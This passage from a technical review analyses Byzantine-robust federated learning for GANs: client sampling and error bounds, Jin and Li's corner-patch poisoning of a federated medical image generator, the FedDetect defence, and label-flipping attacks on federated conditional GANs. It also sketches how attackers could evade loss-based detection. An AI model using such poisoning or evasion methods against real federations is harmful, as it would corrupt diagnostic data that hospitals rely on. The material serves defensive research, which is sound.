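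A federation of phones may have far more clients than any aggregation rule requires, but the server usually samples only a few each round, and the malicious share of the sample varies. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten, the sample will contain two malicious clients on average, but five or more in about 2.5% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, malicious clients would make up at least half the sample about 25 times, and no rule that uses only the current round's updates can guarantee protection in those rounds.

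Krum and Bulyan lose their guarantees much more often. With ten updates, Krum can tolerate three malicious ones, and about 11% of draws contain more. Bulyan can tolerate only one, and about 64% of draws contain more.

Drawing more clients quickly reduces the risk of losing the honest majority:

| Clients drawn from the 100 | Rounds in which half or more are malicious | Chance of at least one such round in 1,000 |
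|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 0.065% | 48% |
| 30 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

The size of the whole pool matters much less. If 20% of a million clients were malicious, a draw of ten would contain five or more of them in 3.3% of rounds, slightly more often than with a pool of 100.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a formula for a safe draw. For training to keep an honest majority in all T rounds with probability p, it is enough to draw

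$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1/(4\delta(1-\delta))\right)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients, where δ is the malicious share of the pool. For 1,000 rounds, a malicious share of 20% and a probability of 99%, this gives 60 clients. The total number of clients does not appear in the formula, which has to cover pools of any size and so errs on the side of safety. For a pool of 100, drawing 30 already meets the same target.

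They tested the effect of the number of clients drawn per round on a classifier of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, and 500 rounds. The server combined nearest neighbour mixing with a trimmed mean. Training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. Their theory also predicts that the benefit of drawing more clients eventually levels off. For 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and 500 rounds, it predicts that drawing about 200 per round gives an error of the same order as using all 1,000.

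The probabilities are the same for a GAN, but a bad round could be harder to repair. A server training a classifier might notice a sudden drop in test accuracy and revert to an earlier model. In a GAN, neither network's loss reveals such a drop in quality, so the server would have to examine the generated samples, for example by computing FID against real images, which it may not have.

A large pool also causes a problem for the version of FedGAN in which clients keep their discriminators. If the server draws ten of 100 clients each round, each discriminator trains only about once every ten rounds, and the generator may have changed a lot in between. With 1,000 clients, the average gap would be 100 rounds. Client momentum has a similar problem because it relies on a client's earlier gradients, which Allouah and colleagues point out is impractical when each client rarely takes part. Their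 experiments did not include GANs, so it is unknown how much these effects would change the generated samples.

### More clients, larger batches or neither

When every client takes part, the value of adding more depends on where the error comes from. Let n again be the number of clients, N the number of examples each one holds, and δ the malicious share. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of smaller order than

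$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

This result assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, and clients whose data come from the same distribution. A GAN's objective is not strongly convex, so the formula is only a guide. But both of the formula's terms come from estimating a mean from noisy updates, which a server training a GAN also has to do.

An honest client's gradient has a typical error proportional to 1/√N. Averaging over n clients reduces this error by a factor of √n, which gives the second term. Attackers can shift the estimate by a fraction δ of one client's typical error, which gives the first. With constants left out, the two terms are as follows:

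| Clients | Examples per client | Malicious share | Error from attackers | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 400 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 100 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 0.063 | 0.01 |

If the malicious share of clients stays at 20%, going from 10 clients to 100 cuts the sampling error by more than two thirds. Going from 100 to 1,000 helps much less, because the error from attackers stays at 0.02 and is already larger than the sampling error. The two errors are equal when n = 1/δ², which is 25 clients for a malicious share of 20% and 400 for a share of 5%.

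Giving each of the 100 clients four times as much data halves both terms. Adding clients can also reduce both, but only if the new clients are mostly honest. Two attackers make up 20% of ten clients but only 2% of 100. An attacker who can register fake clients would keep this share from falling.

The second and last rows of the table have the same total amount of data, but the last row has ten times as many clients. The sampling error is the same in both, but the error from attackers more than triples in the last row because each honest update is noisier, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. Splitting a hospital into several clients to reach Krum's minimum could therefore do harm, especially since all of those clients would be malicious if the hospital were.

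Larger batches make honest updates less noisy, as in Tupitsa and colleagues' bound, so they can do some of the same work as more clients. Taking more local steps has a similar effect. In the bound by Allouah and colleagues for federated averaging with a robust rule, the error that remains after long training is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat{b}}{\hat{n}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

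where the server draws $\hat{n}$ clients and tolerates $\hat{b}$ malicious ones, K is the number of local steps, σ² is the noise in each gradient and ζ² is the heterogeneity. In their classifier experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. The local steps must become smaller as K grows, or the clients' models drift apart. In a GAN this drift affects two networks that are also responding to each other, so the benefit may run out sooner.

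Model size affects the error too. Zhu and colleagues assume only that the variance of the gradient in any single direction is at most σ². For a model with d parameters, they prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{N} + \frac{d}{nN}}$$

The malicious share enters here as √δ instead of δ because the assumptions about the shape of the noise are weaker than those of Yin and colleagues. The sampling part of the limit grows with the number of parameters d and shrinks as clients are added. Filtering and no-regret come close to this limit with suitable settings. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median do not, because their worst-case error from attackers is at least of order σ√(δd/N). Adding clients cannot reduce this error if the malicious share stays the same. For a million parameters, the error is 1,000 times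 the corresponding part of the limit.

If a server joins a generator and a discriminator of equal size into one vector, d doubles. By the formula, the server would need twice as many clients to keep the same sampling error as for one network. A classifier with as many parameters as the two networks combined would need just as many clients, so the extra demand comes from the number of parameters, not from adversarial training.

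Larger batches do not remove the error caused by differences between clients' data, by the same bound. Adding clients does not remove it either if the malicious share stays the same. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. This fraction is one third for f = 20 attackers among n = 100 clients, and also for 200 among 1,000.

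More clients can protect a rare class if the number of attackers does not grow with them. In the earlier example, eight clients sent 0, two with a rare class sent 5, and a trimmed mean built to tolerate two attackers returned 0 instead of 1. With 80 clients at 0 and 20 at 5, the same rule would discard only two of the 20 rare updates and return about 0.94. If it had to tolerate 20 attackers, it would discard all 20 rare updates and return 0 again.

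## How does one client with marked images spoil the shared generator?

Jin and Li (2022) describe the most direct experiment on a malicious client in FedGAN in a workshop paper, *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*. It used only four clients and showed that one of them could ruin a shared generator of skin lesion images by putting the same small patch on all its training images. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, the journal extension published a year later, adds chest X-rays, class labels and a comparison of defences.

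### The experiment

The journal paper splits each of two data sets randomly and equally among four clients that simulate hospitals. Each client gets 824 or 825 images of benign and malignant skin lesions from one data set, and 1,464 chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia from the other. The workshop paper uses 1,000 skin images per client and no labels. In each of 200 rounds, every client makes one pass through its data, training its discriminator and generator in turn, and sends the generator to the server, which averages the four generators. The clients keep their discriminators because an attacker might be able to reconstruct private images from the discriminators' gradients.

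One client, picked at random, is malicious. It follows the training procedure exactly, but its data is corrupted by a patch that is always in the bottom right corner of the image. The patch is a block of random colours on skin images and a white square on X-rays. The images are 256 pixels wide and the patch is 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide, so it covers 0.39%, 1.6% or 6.25% of the image.

Jin and Li argue that this limited attacker is realistic for hospitals, because the federation's organiser can require everyone to run trusted software on trusted hardware. They also point out that many medical images already contain marks that look like such patches. A hospital whose equipment stamped every image in the same corner might therefore do similar damage by accident.

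### How the damage spreads

The damage starts in the malicious client's discriminator. Every real image it trains on has the patch, and at first no generated image does, so it can tell real from generated images by checking one corner, without learning what a lesion looks like. Jin and Li observed that this discriminator's loss approached zero almost from the start of training, while the losses of the honest clients' discriminators fluctuated as usual.

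Training of the client's generator suffers next, because a discriminator that relies only on the corner provides no useful feedback for drawing a better lesion. The discriminator classifies nearly all of the generator's images as fake, so the generator's loss becomes high.

The final damage is severe enough to suggest that the malicious client's generator gets worse. If the client returned the server's generator unchanged, averaging it with three honest ones would only make each step a quarter shorter. A confident discriminator can either shrink the generator's gradient or make it erratic, depending on the loss. The two papers give different formulas for the loss, one of each kind. Either effect could do harm here, because the clients use the Adam optimiser, which can turn even very small gradients into steps of roughly normal size.

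Averaging then spreads the damage, because the malicious client's generator has a quarter of the weight and all four clients start the next round from the averaged generator. Honest clients repair some of the damage in each round, but the malicious client keeps adding more.

In a simple model, the malicious client adds 1 to the error it receives each round, while each of the three honest clients removes half of it. The error in the shared generator settles at 2/3, because the honest clients then send back 1/3 each and the malicious one sends 5/3, which average to 2/3. If honest clients removed only a tenth of the error per round, it would settle at about 3.3. The real repair rate is unknown, but it may fall as training goes on, because honest discriminators can easily reject badly damaged images and may then give their generators poor feedback.

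### How this differs from a backdoor in a classifier

Jin and Li call their attack a backdoor, but it does something different from a backdoor in a classifier. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) describes the usual kind, in which an attacker marks some training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but misclassifies any image with the mark. In one of the paper's experiments on pictures of clothing, the attacked classifier labelled every marked sandal a sneaker, yet its overall accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.5% without an attack, so testing it on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

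A generator takes random noise as its input, so there is no image on which an attacker could later place the mark. In Jin and Li's attack, the patch matters only during training, when it gives one discriminator a shortcut. As a result, the generator produces bad images for everyone. Ozdayi and colleagues would class this as an untargeted attack, meant to make training diverge or settle on a poor model. Jin and Li mention that other researchers have built GANs that misbehave when given a special noise vector, which is closer to a true backdoor, but they did not test such an attack in a federation.

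Jin and Li's attack also needs less control over the client than some backdoors do, because the client never tampers with its update. The attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) uses the client's direct influence over the joint model to replace it with a corrupted one.

A ruined generator is easier to notice than a hidden backdoor, because anyone who looks at the images can see something is wrong. Finding the client responsible is harder, because the server receives only four sets of generator parameters.

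### How bad the images become

The journal paper measures damage with LPIPS, a score for the perceptual distance between generated and original images. With a 32-pixel patch, the score rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.74 to 1.03 for malignant ones. On chest X-rays, the same patch size raised it from 0.37 to 0.62 for healthy patients and from 0.42 to 0.63 for those with pneumonia. Jin and Li judged that the attacked images had lost essential information about the disease and were useless for diagnosis.

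In their workshop paper, Jin and Li used FID instead. Even the smallest patch raised it from 122 to 394. FID is unreliable for small sets of images, so they also computed the Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure for which lower is again better. It rose from 0.070 to 0.455.

A larger patch did not always do more damage. The 32-pixel patch was the most harmful on skin images, and the 64-pixel patch was the most harmful on X-rays. Jin and Li explain that the patch affects the shared generator only indirectly, through one discriminator. Once that discriminator can reliably detect the patch, making it bigger may add little damage.

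### FedDetect

Jin and Li's defence, FedDetect, uses the high generator loss as a warning sign. It works as follows:

1. The server gives all clients equal weight. In every round, each client sends its generator and the loss that generator had against the client's own discriminator.
2. For the first ten rounds, the server only averages. This gives the malicious discriminator time to overfit the patch and stand out.
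3. From then on, the server runs an isolation forest on the reported losses to find outliers.
4. If it flags at least one client but fewer than half of them, the server adds one to each flagged client's count c and multiplies that client's weight by d^c, where d is 0.9 for skin images and 0.8 for X-rays.
5. The server rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages the generators.

An isolation forest splits a set of values at random points until each value stands alone, and repeats this many times. Outliers tend to need fewer splits. Suppose the four losses are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 5. The first split falls somewhere between 0.7 and 5, and about 95% of the time it lands above 0.9 and separates the 5 at once. The forest turns the average number of splits, h, into a score,

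$$2^{-h/C}$$

where C depends only on the number of values and is about 2.17 for four. The loss of 5 scores about 0.72 and the others between 0.39 and 0.46, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the outlier.

The penalty grows quickly because each new flag multiplies the weight by a smaller number than the last. After c flags, the client's weight relative to an unflagged one is

$$d^{\,1+2+\dots+c} = d^{\,c(c+1)/2}$$

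With d = 0.9 and three honest clients that are never flagged, the malicious client's share falls from 25% to about 6% after five flags and 0.1% after ten. By then it has almost no influence, although it can still take part.

### Comparing the defences

Jin and Li compared FedDetect with three kinds of defence designed for classifiers. For fine-tuning, they trained the generator for another 200 epochs on 500 clean images per class. For data augmentation, they randomly flipped or rotated images before training, because some backdoors in classifiers depend on the exact position of the mark. They called the third defence "robust aggregation".

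The table gives LPIPS averaged over both classes, and for the defences also over the three patch sizes. Lower is better.

| Setting | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 32-pixel patch, no defence | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flipping or rotating images | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| "Robust aggregation" | 1.00 | 0.79 |

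FedDetect brought the scores almost back to what they were without an attack. Flipping and rotation probably failed because they only move the patch. A discriminator can learn to detect the patch in several places and still ignore the lesion.

FedDetect had the lowest score in ten of the twelve combinations of class and patch size. In one exception, for malignant lesions and a 32-pixel patch, fine-tuning scored 0.57, well below the unattacked generator's 0.74. Attacking and then repairing a generator is unlikely to have improved it that much, which shows how noisy the measure is. LPIPS is also a weak measure of diversity, and the journal paper does not report FID, so some of the generators in its comparison of defences may have produced good images of only a few kinds.

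### The effect on diagnosis

Jin and Li also tested whether the generated images were useful. They trained a classifier to diagnose skin lesions or pneumonia from between 1 and 500 real images per class, with or without 1,000 generated images per class, and repeated each setting five times. This resembles the situation of a hospital that supplements a small dataset with synthetic images from the federation.

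With one real skin image per class, adding generated images raised accuracy from 0.50 (chance level) to 0.73. With 500 real images per class, adding images from the generator protected by FedDetect raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.80. On X-rays, generated images helped mainly when there were fewer than about 200 real ones per class. For both skin images and X-rays, images generated under attack with FedDetect were about as useful as those generated without an attack.

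A hospital that added images from the unprotected generator to its training data without checking them could end up with a worse diagnostic tool than if it had used only its own data. On X-rays, classifiers trained with these images had the lowest accuracy throughout. On skin images, they had the lowest accuracy once there were more than 200 real images per class.

These results are stronger evidence for FedDetect than the LPIPS scores, because they measure something a hospital would care about and include repeated runs of the classifier, but they do not cover the other defences.

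### What "robust aggregation" means in this study

Jin and Li tested only one "robust aggregation" rule, which Ozdayi and colleagues designed against backdoors in classifiers, so its poor result is not evidence against Krum or the median. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates, counting +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. If the absolute value of the total reaches a threshold θ, the server applies the average update as usual; otherwise, it applies the average in the opposite direction.

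The reversal is meant to remove whatever the attacker is trying to teach the model. Ozdayi and colleagues assume that honest and malicious clients will disagree about which way to move at least some parameters, and that reversing the updates to those parameters will raise the loss on the attacker's task. The method worked well on classifiers. On the clothing images, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. The coordinate-wise median left the backdoor fully intact.

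Ozdayi and colleagues say the rule's threshold should lie between one more than the number of malicious clients and the number of honest ones. With four clients, one of them malicious, that leaves only 2 or 3. Four signs can only add up to 0, ±2 or ±4, so a threshold of 2 reverses a parameter's update when the clients split two against two. A threshold of 3 also reverses it when they split three against one, which lets one client reverse an update the other three agree on. For example, if three honest clients send +1 and the malicious one sends −1, the average is 0.5, but with a threshold of 3 the server applies −0.5.

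Jin and Li do not report whether they used a threshold of 2 or 3, but either could reverse the updates to many parameters. If the clients' signs were random, a threshold of 2 would reverse 37.5% of the parameters and a threshold of 3 would reverse 87.5%. The convergence proof by Ozdayi and colleagues assumes that any given parameter is reversed less than 25% of the time. To meet that assumption with four independent clients, each client would have to agree with the common direction more than 71% of the time for a threshold of 2, and more than about 93% of the time for a threshold of 3.

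In experiments with far more clients, classifiers also lost accuracy when the threshold was high. With 40 clients, Ozdayi and colleagues raised the threshold to 12, 16 and 20 as they increased the malicious share from 20% to 40%. Accuracy fell to 89.6%, 86.6% and 82.5%, while plain averaging stayed near 93%. The highest of these thresholds is half the number of clients, and with four clients even the lowest allowed threshold is half.

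GAN training may make honest clients disagree more often. Each client trains its generator against a private discriminator, and these discriminators develop separately for 200 rounds. Two discriminators can lead to opposite changes to the same parameter, even for honest clients with similar data. Reversing such an update makes the generator worse at fooling the discriminators, and the server has no common loss to correct this.

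The scores fit this explanation. On X-rays, "robust aggregation" averaged 0.79, worse than the 0.63 for a 32-pixel patch with no defence. Its scores barely changed with patch size, staying between 0.77 and 0.79 on X-rays and between 0.97 and 1.04 on skin images. This suggests that the rule itself did much of the damage. A run without an attacker would have tested this directly, but Jin and Li don't report one.

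### Would the median have done better?

The study doesn't show how Krum, the median or the trimmed mean would have performed. Four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee against one attacker, but enough for the other two rules. With four clients, those two rules give the same result. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that the median of four values is the average of the middle two, which is also the trimmed mean after dropping one value from each end.

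The median is worth testing against Jin and Li's attack, which stops the model from converging. Ozdayi and colleagues note that researchers developed the median and similar rules mainly against attacks of this type. The defence that Jin and Li tested was designed for hidden backdoors.

Median aggregation has worked in a similar federation without a GAN. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained a network at four hospitals to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They replaced some or all of one hospital's training data with noise. They then measured the error in Hounsfield units, the CT density scale, at the other three hospitals and at a fifth that took no part in training.

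When the largest hospital trained on pure noise, plain averaging gave errors of 740 to 790 units and useless images. Using the median instead reduced the errors to between 85 and 131, compared with 87 to 119 at the same hospitals when no hospital was malicious, but at one hospital the error stayed about 30 units above its normal level. With only 10% noise, the median was sometimes slightly worse than averaging. Raggio and colleagues suggest that mild corruption may look like ordinary differences between hospitals.

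This experiment shows that a median can protect an image-generating network with only four clients, even when their data differ. But the network had no discriminator, and every synthetic scan had a real one to match, so each client minimised a single loss. In Jin and Li's federation, the median would have to combine generators trained against four different discriminators. It is an open question whether the median would still protect the network, but a fairly small experiment would answer it.

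### What FedDetect takes for granted

FedDetect relies on clients to report their losses truthfully. A malicious client that controlled its own software could report a normal-looking loss each round and keep its full weight. The server could not check the loss, because calculating it requires a discriminator that never leaves the client. Jin and Li rule out this attack by assuming that clients run trusted software.

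*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) also monitors clients' losses after a warm-up phase, and its malicious client falsifies the losses it reports. The method detects this client because the false losses jump and change inconsistently. A more careful attacker could report losses that follow the honest clients' trend. The paper concludes that monitoring losses is sufficient to detect malicious behaviour, but its experiment supports this only for reports that look abnormal.

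Even an attacker who can change only the data has options that Jin and Li did not test. It could mark half of its images, or use a fainter patch, so that its discriminator overfits less and the generator's loss looks more ordinary. This might also reduce the damage, and nobody has measured how much an attacker could do while staying below the detection threshold.

The defence also assumes that honest clients have similar losses, which was likely in these experiments because each client held a random quarter of the same data. A hospital with unusual patients might have a generator loss that is consistently a little higher or lower than the others. An isolation forest's scores depend only on the relative spacing of the values, so losses of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.743 get the same scores as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 5. The server penalises flagged clients only if they make up fewer than half of the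 total, which gives some protection. If the four losses are evenly spaced, the highest and lowest both score 0.56, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags both, so the server penalises neither.

False alarms matter because a client's flag count never goes down. A client flagged in 5% of the 190 rounds after the warm-up would collect about ten flags, enough to reduce its share to 0.1% if no other client had any. Even a difference of two flags matters. With d = 0.9, an honest client with 12 flags has only about 9% of the weight of one with 10. If the unusual client were the only one with images of a rare disease, the generator could lose that disease almost entirely. In Jin and Li's tests, the malicious client was probably the outlier nearly every time, which would have protected the honest clients. They report no test of FedDetect without an attacker, where every flag would be a false alarm.

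Several attackers could also make one another harder to detect. Suppose five clients have losses of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 5 and 5.1. The first split usually separates the two attackers from the honest clients, but separating the attackers from each other takes a second split. Their scores fall to about 0.58, while the highest honest score rises to 0.51. A cut-off of 0.5 would now flag four of the five clients, and the server would ignore the result. A higher cut-off would work here, but the server would have to know in advance where to set it. Jin and Li tested only one attacker among four clients, and name larger federations as future work.

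### Changing how clients train

The workshop paper tests another defence, meant to stop the malicious discriminator from becoming overconfident. Every client, including the malicious one, trains with WGAN-GP, a version of the Wasserstein GAN that penalises the discriminator if its score changes too steeply as the image changes. The discriminator can then raise its score only by a limited amount when it spots the patch, and the generator continues to get usable gradients. Jin and Li combined this with their loss-based detection, which they later named FedDetect.

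| Setting, with a 16-pixel patch where attacked | FID |
|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary GAN | 121.76 |
| Attack, no defence | 393.86 |
| Attack, loss-based detection | 131.72 |
| Attack, WGAN-GP | 110.40 |
| Attack, both defences | 102.53 |

WGAN-GP alone more than repaired the damage as measured by FID. But some of its generated images still showed the patch, more obviously when the patch was larger. This suggests that the malicious client's feedback had become good enough to teach the generator to draw the patch. The generator is trained as if the patch were a normal feature of a quarter of all the real images. Adding the loss-based detection removed the patch completely.

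Images with a visible defect had an FID of 110, compared with 122 for images without one, which shows how little FID can reveal about a small mark in some of the images. The lower score does not mean that the attack improved the generator. Jin and Li say the scores were probably better because WGAN-GP is more stable than the ordinary GAN, but they also changed the optimiser and the way the network normalises its internal values. They did not train WGAN-GP without an attack, so there is no fair baseline for judging how much damage remained.

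### Work since 2023

Few researchers have followed up on this attack. In their 2024 review, Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro list only five papers on attempts to corrupt a federated GAN or on related security weaknesses, two of them by Jin and Li. They found none on attacks against federated diffusion models, to which Jin and Li hoped to extend FedDetect. They also noted that most studies of federated generative models use few clients.

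No later study appears to have repeated the patch experiment with the median, with more clients or with data that differ between hospitals. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, the closest recent work on federated conditional GANs, studies attacks that falsify the labels but leave the images unchanged, and its server uses plain averaging with no defence.

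## What do false labels do to a generator that produces images by class?

When a client falsifies labels, the harm can be harder to see than when it marks its images, which ruins the shared generator's pictures for everyone. The falsely labeled images are all real and undamaged, so the generator can go on producing sharp, varied pictures, some of which show the wrong class. A hospital that requests images of malignant lesions might receive a set in which one in six shows a convincing benign lesion.

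In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh study this attack under federated averaging. The malicious clients agree on a source class and a target label, such as cats and the label "dog". Each client relabels its cats as dogs, trains as usual and returns its parameters. A client needs to know only the model's architecture, the loss and the list of labels. In a stronger variant called oversampling, each client also gives the source images extra weight during training.

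### Ten clients and two classes

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and each holds one unit of data, split equally between images of two classes, A and B. Two malicious clients relabel all their A images as B. The eight honest clients contribute 4 units labelled B, all correct. The two malicious clients contribute 2 units labelled B, of which 1 unit shows class A. Class A therefore makes up 1/6 of the data labelled B. A generator that learned this data perfectly would produce an A for one in six requests for a B. Requests for an A would still produce an A, because every image labelled A is labelled correctly.

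If the malicious clients repeat each relabelled image five times, class A images make up 5/6 of their training instead of half. Their weight in the server's average does not change, so class A's share of the training labelled B rises to 5/18 (27.8%). That share can't exceed 1/3 however often they repeat the images, because the two clients supply only 2 of the 6 units labelled B.

Shah and Ghosh use a different formula for the share, which they call β:

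$$\beta = \frac{\alpha p r \Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha p r \Pi_s}$$

α is the malicious share of clients, p is the fraction of source images they relabel, and r is the extra weight. $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the source and target classes' shares of the data. Without extra weight, the formula also gives 1/6, but with r = 5 it gives 1/2 because it lets the repeated images increase the client's total weight. The paper's algorithm does not allow this increase, since each client divides its loss by the total weight of its images. A client could still reach 1/2 by reporting the repeated images as additional data, if the server accepted the reported amount.

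An attacker has more influence over a label that honest clients seldom use. If two of ten clients were malicious and trained only on relabelled images, they could supply 5/7 of the data under the target label when ten classes are equally common. Rare classes are vulnerable even if the malicious clients don't repeat relabelled images. If 90% of every client's images were A and 10% were B, relabelling A as B would add 1.8 images of A for every real image of B, and 64% of the images labelled B would be wrong.

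These shares describe the clients' pooled data. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) explains that an ideal conditional GAN trained on such data learns exactly this mixture. But FedGAN averages parameters, not distributions. If one client's generator always produced 0 and another's always produced 1, a mixture would contain both values, while a generator with averaged parameters might always produce 0.5. The clients' generators should stay closer together than that because they restart from a shared model every round, so the mixture is a reasonable approximation, though nobody has proved it for FedGAN.

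### Damage and detectability in theory

Shah and Ghosh describe the attack's effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q fits samples from a distribution P:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two are identical and large when Q gives low probability to samples that are common under P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

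Let $P_s$ and $P_t$ be the true distributions of the source and target classes, and let $\tilde{P}_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s$ be the poisoned distribution under the target label. For small β, Shah and Ghosh prove that

$$KL(P_s\|\tilde{P}_t) \approx KL(P_s\|P_t) - \beta\chi^2, \qquad KL(P_t\|\tilde{P}_t) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\chi^2$$

where χ² is a constant that measures how different the two classes are. By the first formula, the images under the target label become more like the source class in proportion to β. By the second, their divergence from the true target class grows only with β². Shah and Ghosh conclude that the damage grows faster than the evidence of it.

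For example, suppose every image is either round or angular, and 90% of class A but 10% of class B is round. With β = 1/6, about 23% of the images labelled B are round. The divergence from the source class, A, falls from 1.76 to 1.01, while the divergence from the true target class, B, rises only from 0 to 0.06.

This argument depends on using the KL divergence as the detector. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when there is no attack, so it rises slowly at first under any small disturbance. But the fraction of wrong images is β itself, which an accurate classifier could estimate by counting. Shah and Ghosh also show that taking relabelled images from several source classes can weaken the KL signal without lowering β. That would not help the attacker against a classifier, because the total fraction of wrong images would be the same.

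### The experiments

Shah and Ghosh trained conditional GANs with 50 clients, all taking part in every round, and raised the number of malicious clients from 0 to 50 in steps of five. The attackers relabelled every 3 as a 2 in FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. In MNIST they relabelled 3s as 8s, and in CIFAR-10 cats as dogs, with the classes unevenly divided among clients. They gave the source images either normal weight or five times that. The server used plain averaging, weighted by data set size, with no defence.

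The discriminator scores an image x with label y as

$$D(x,y) = h(x)^\top e(y) + b(x)$$

where h(x) is a list of image features and e(y) is a learned vector for the label. The first term measures how well the image matches its label, and b(x) depends on the image alone. False labels mainly distort the first term, so the discriminator can still teach the generator to draw realistic images.

The table gives FID for the oversampling attack, first for all generated images and then for those under the target label.

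| Malicious clients out of 50 | FEMNIST, all | FEMNIST, "2" | MNIST, all | MNIST, "8" | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 9.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 50 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

With five malicious clients, overall FID rose by about 1% or less, but FID for the target label rose by between 44% and 81%. FEMNIST images under the other labels looked the same as before. In Shah and Ghosh's results, the increase in target-label FID was almost proportional to β up to 20 malicious clients, although they describe it as roughly quadratic. Because of this near-proportional growth, even a small attack was easy to see under the target label.

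The measured KL divergences support the theory less well. The theory predicts that as malicious clients are added, the divergence from the true target class rises slowly at first, while the divergence from the source class falls at once. On FEMNIST without oversampling, the divergence from the target class jumped from 0.38 to 39.87 with five malicious clients, then fell to 22.97 with ten. The divergence from the source class was 220.99 without an attack and 223.43 with ten malicious clients, and fell clearly only with 15 or more, so the two changes came in the reverse of the predicted order. Some of the jump may be ordinary variation between separately trained generators. A second run without an attack would have shown how much, but the tables give single values with no error bars.

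### Measures that take account of labels

Overall FID misses the attack because it pools images from all classes. Suppose that FID used a single feature, with an average of 0 for class A and 4 for class B and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the example with ten clients and no repetition, equal numbers of requests for A and B would produce a set in which 7/12 of the images showed class A. Overall FID would be 0.11, but FID for label B alone would be 1.08. If the requests instead matched the label proportions in the poisoned data, six for B to every four for A, exactly half the images would show class A and overall FID would be zero.

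The same pattern appears when one GAN trains on all the data. In *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) relabelled images of five CIFAR-10 classes as similar classes, including cats as dogs and dogs as cats. As the error rate in those classes rose from 10% to 90%, overall FID for one standard GAN improved slightly, from 11.2 to 11.0. Average FID per class worsened from 26.3 to 39.1, and the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class fell from 85.1% to 59.5%. At a 70% error rate, when cats were requested, the classifier identified 36% of the images as cats and 56% as dogs.

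Diffusion models behave similarly. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), adding as many wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images as correct ones raised FID only from 3.49 to 3.62. False labels can also reduce image quality, especially when they are random. When Kaneko and colleagues replaced labels with random ones, overall FID rose from 11.0 at a 10% error rate to 14.8 at 90%.

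Per-class FID needs many real images of each class, and Kaneko and colleagues did not use it on a data set with only 500 per class. It also tends to be higher than overall FID. A generator trained with correct labels in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation* (2026) had an overall FID of 1.68 and an average per-class FID of 8.44. A high FID for one class is therefore informative only when compared with the same class's FID without an attack.

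Another option is to count how often a separate classifier recognises the requested class, as Fan and Liu did. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) calls this GAN-test when the classifier was trained on real images. In the ten-client example, a perfect classifier would recognise 5/6 of the images requested as B and label the rest A, which identifies A as the source class. But a generator that produced the same perfect image of B every time would score 100%. The reverse test, GAN-train, trains a classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones, so a lack of variety also lowers the score. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used a score of this kind to find classes that generators had failed to learn, and found that FID did not predict this score.

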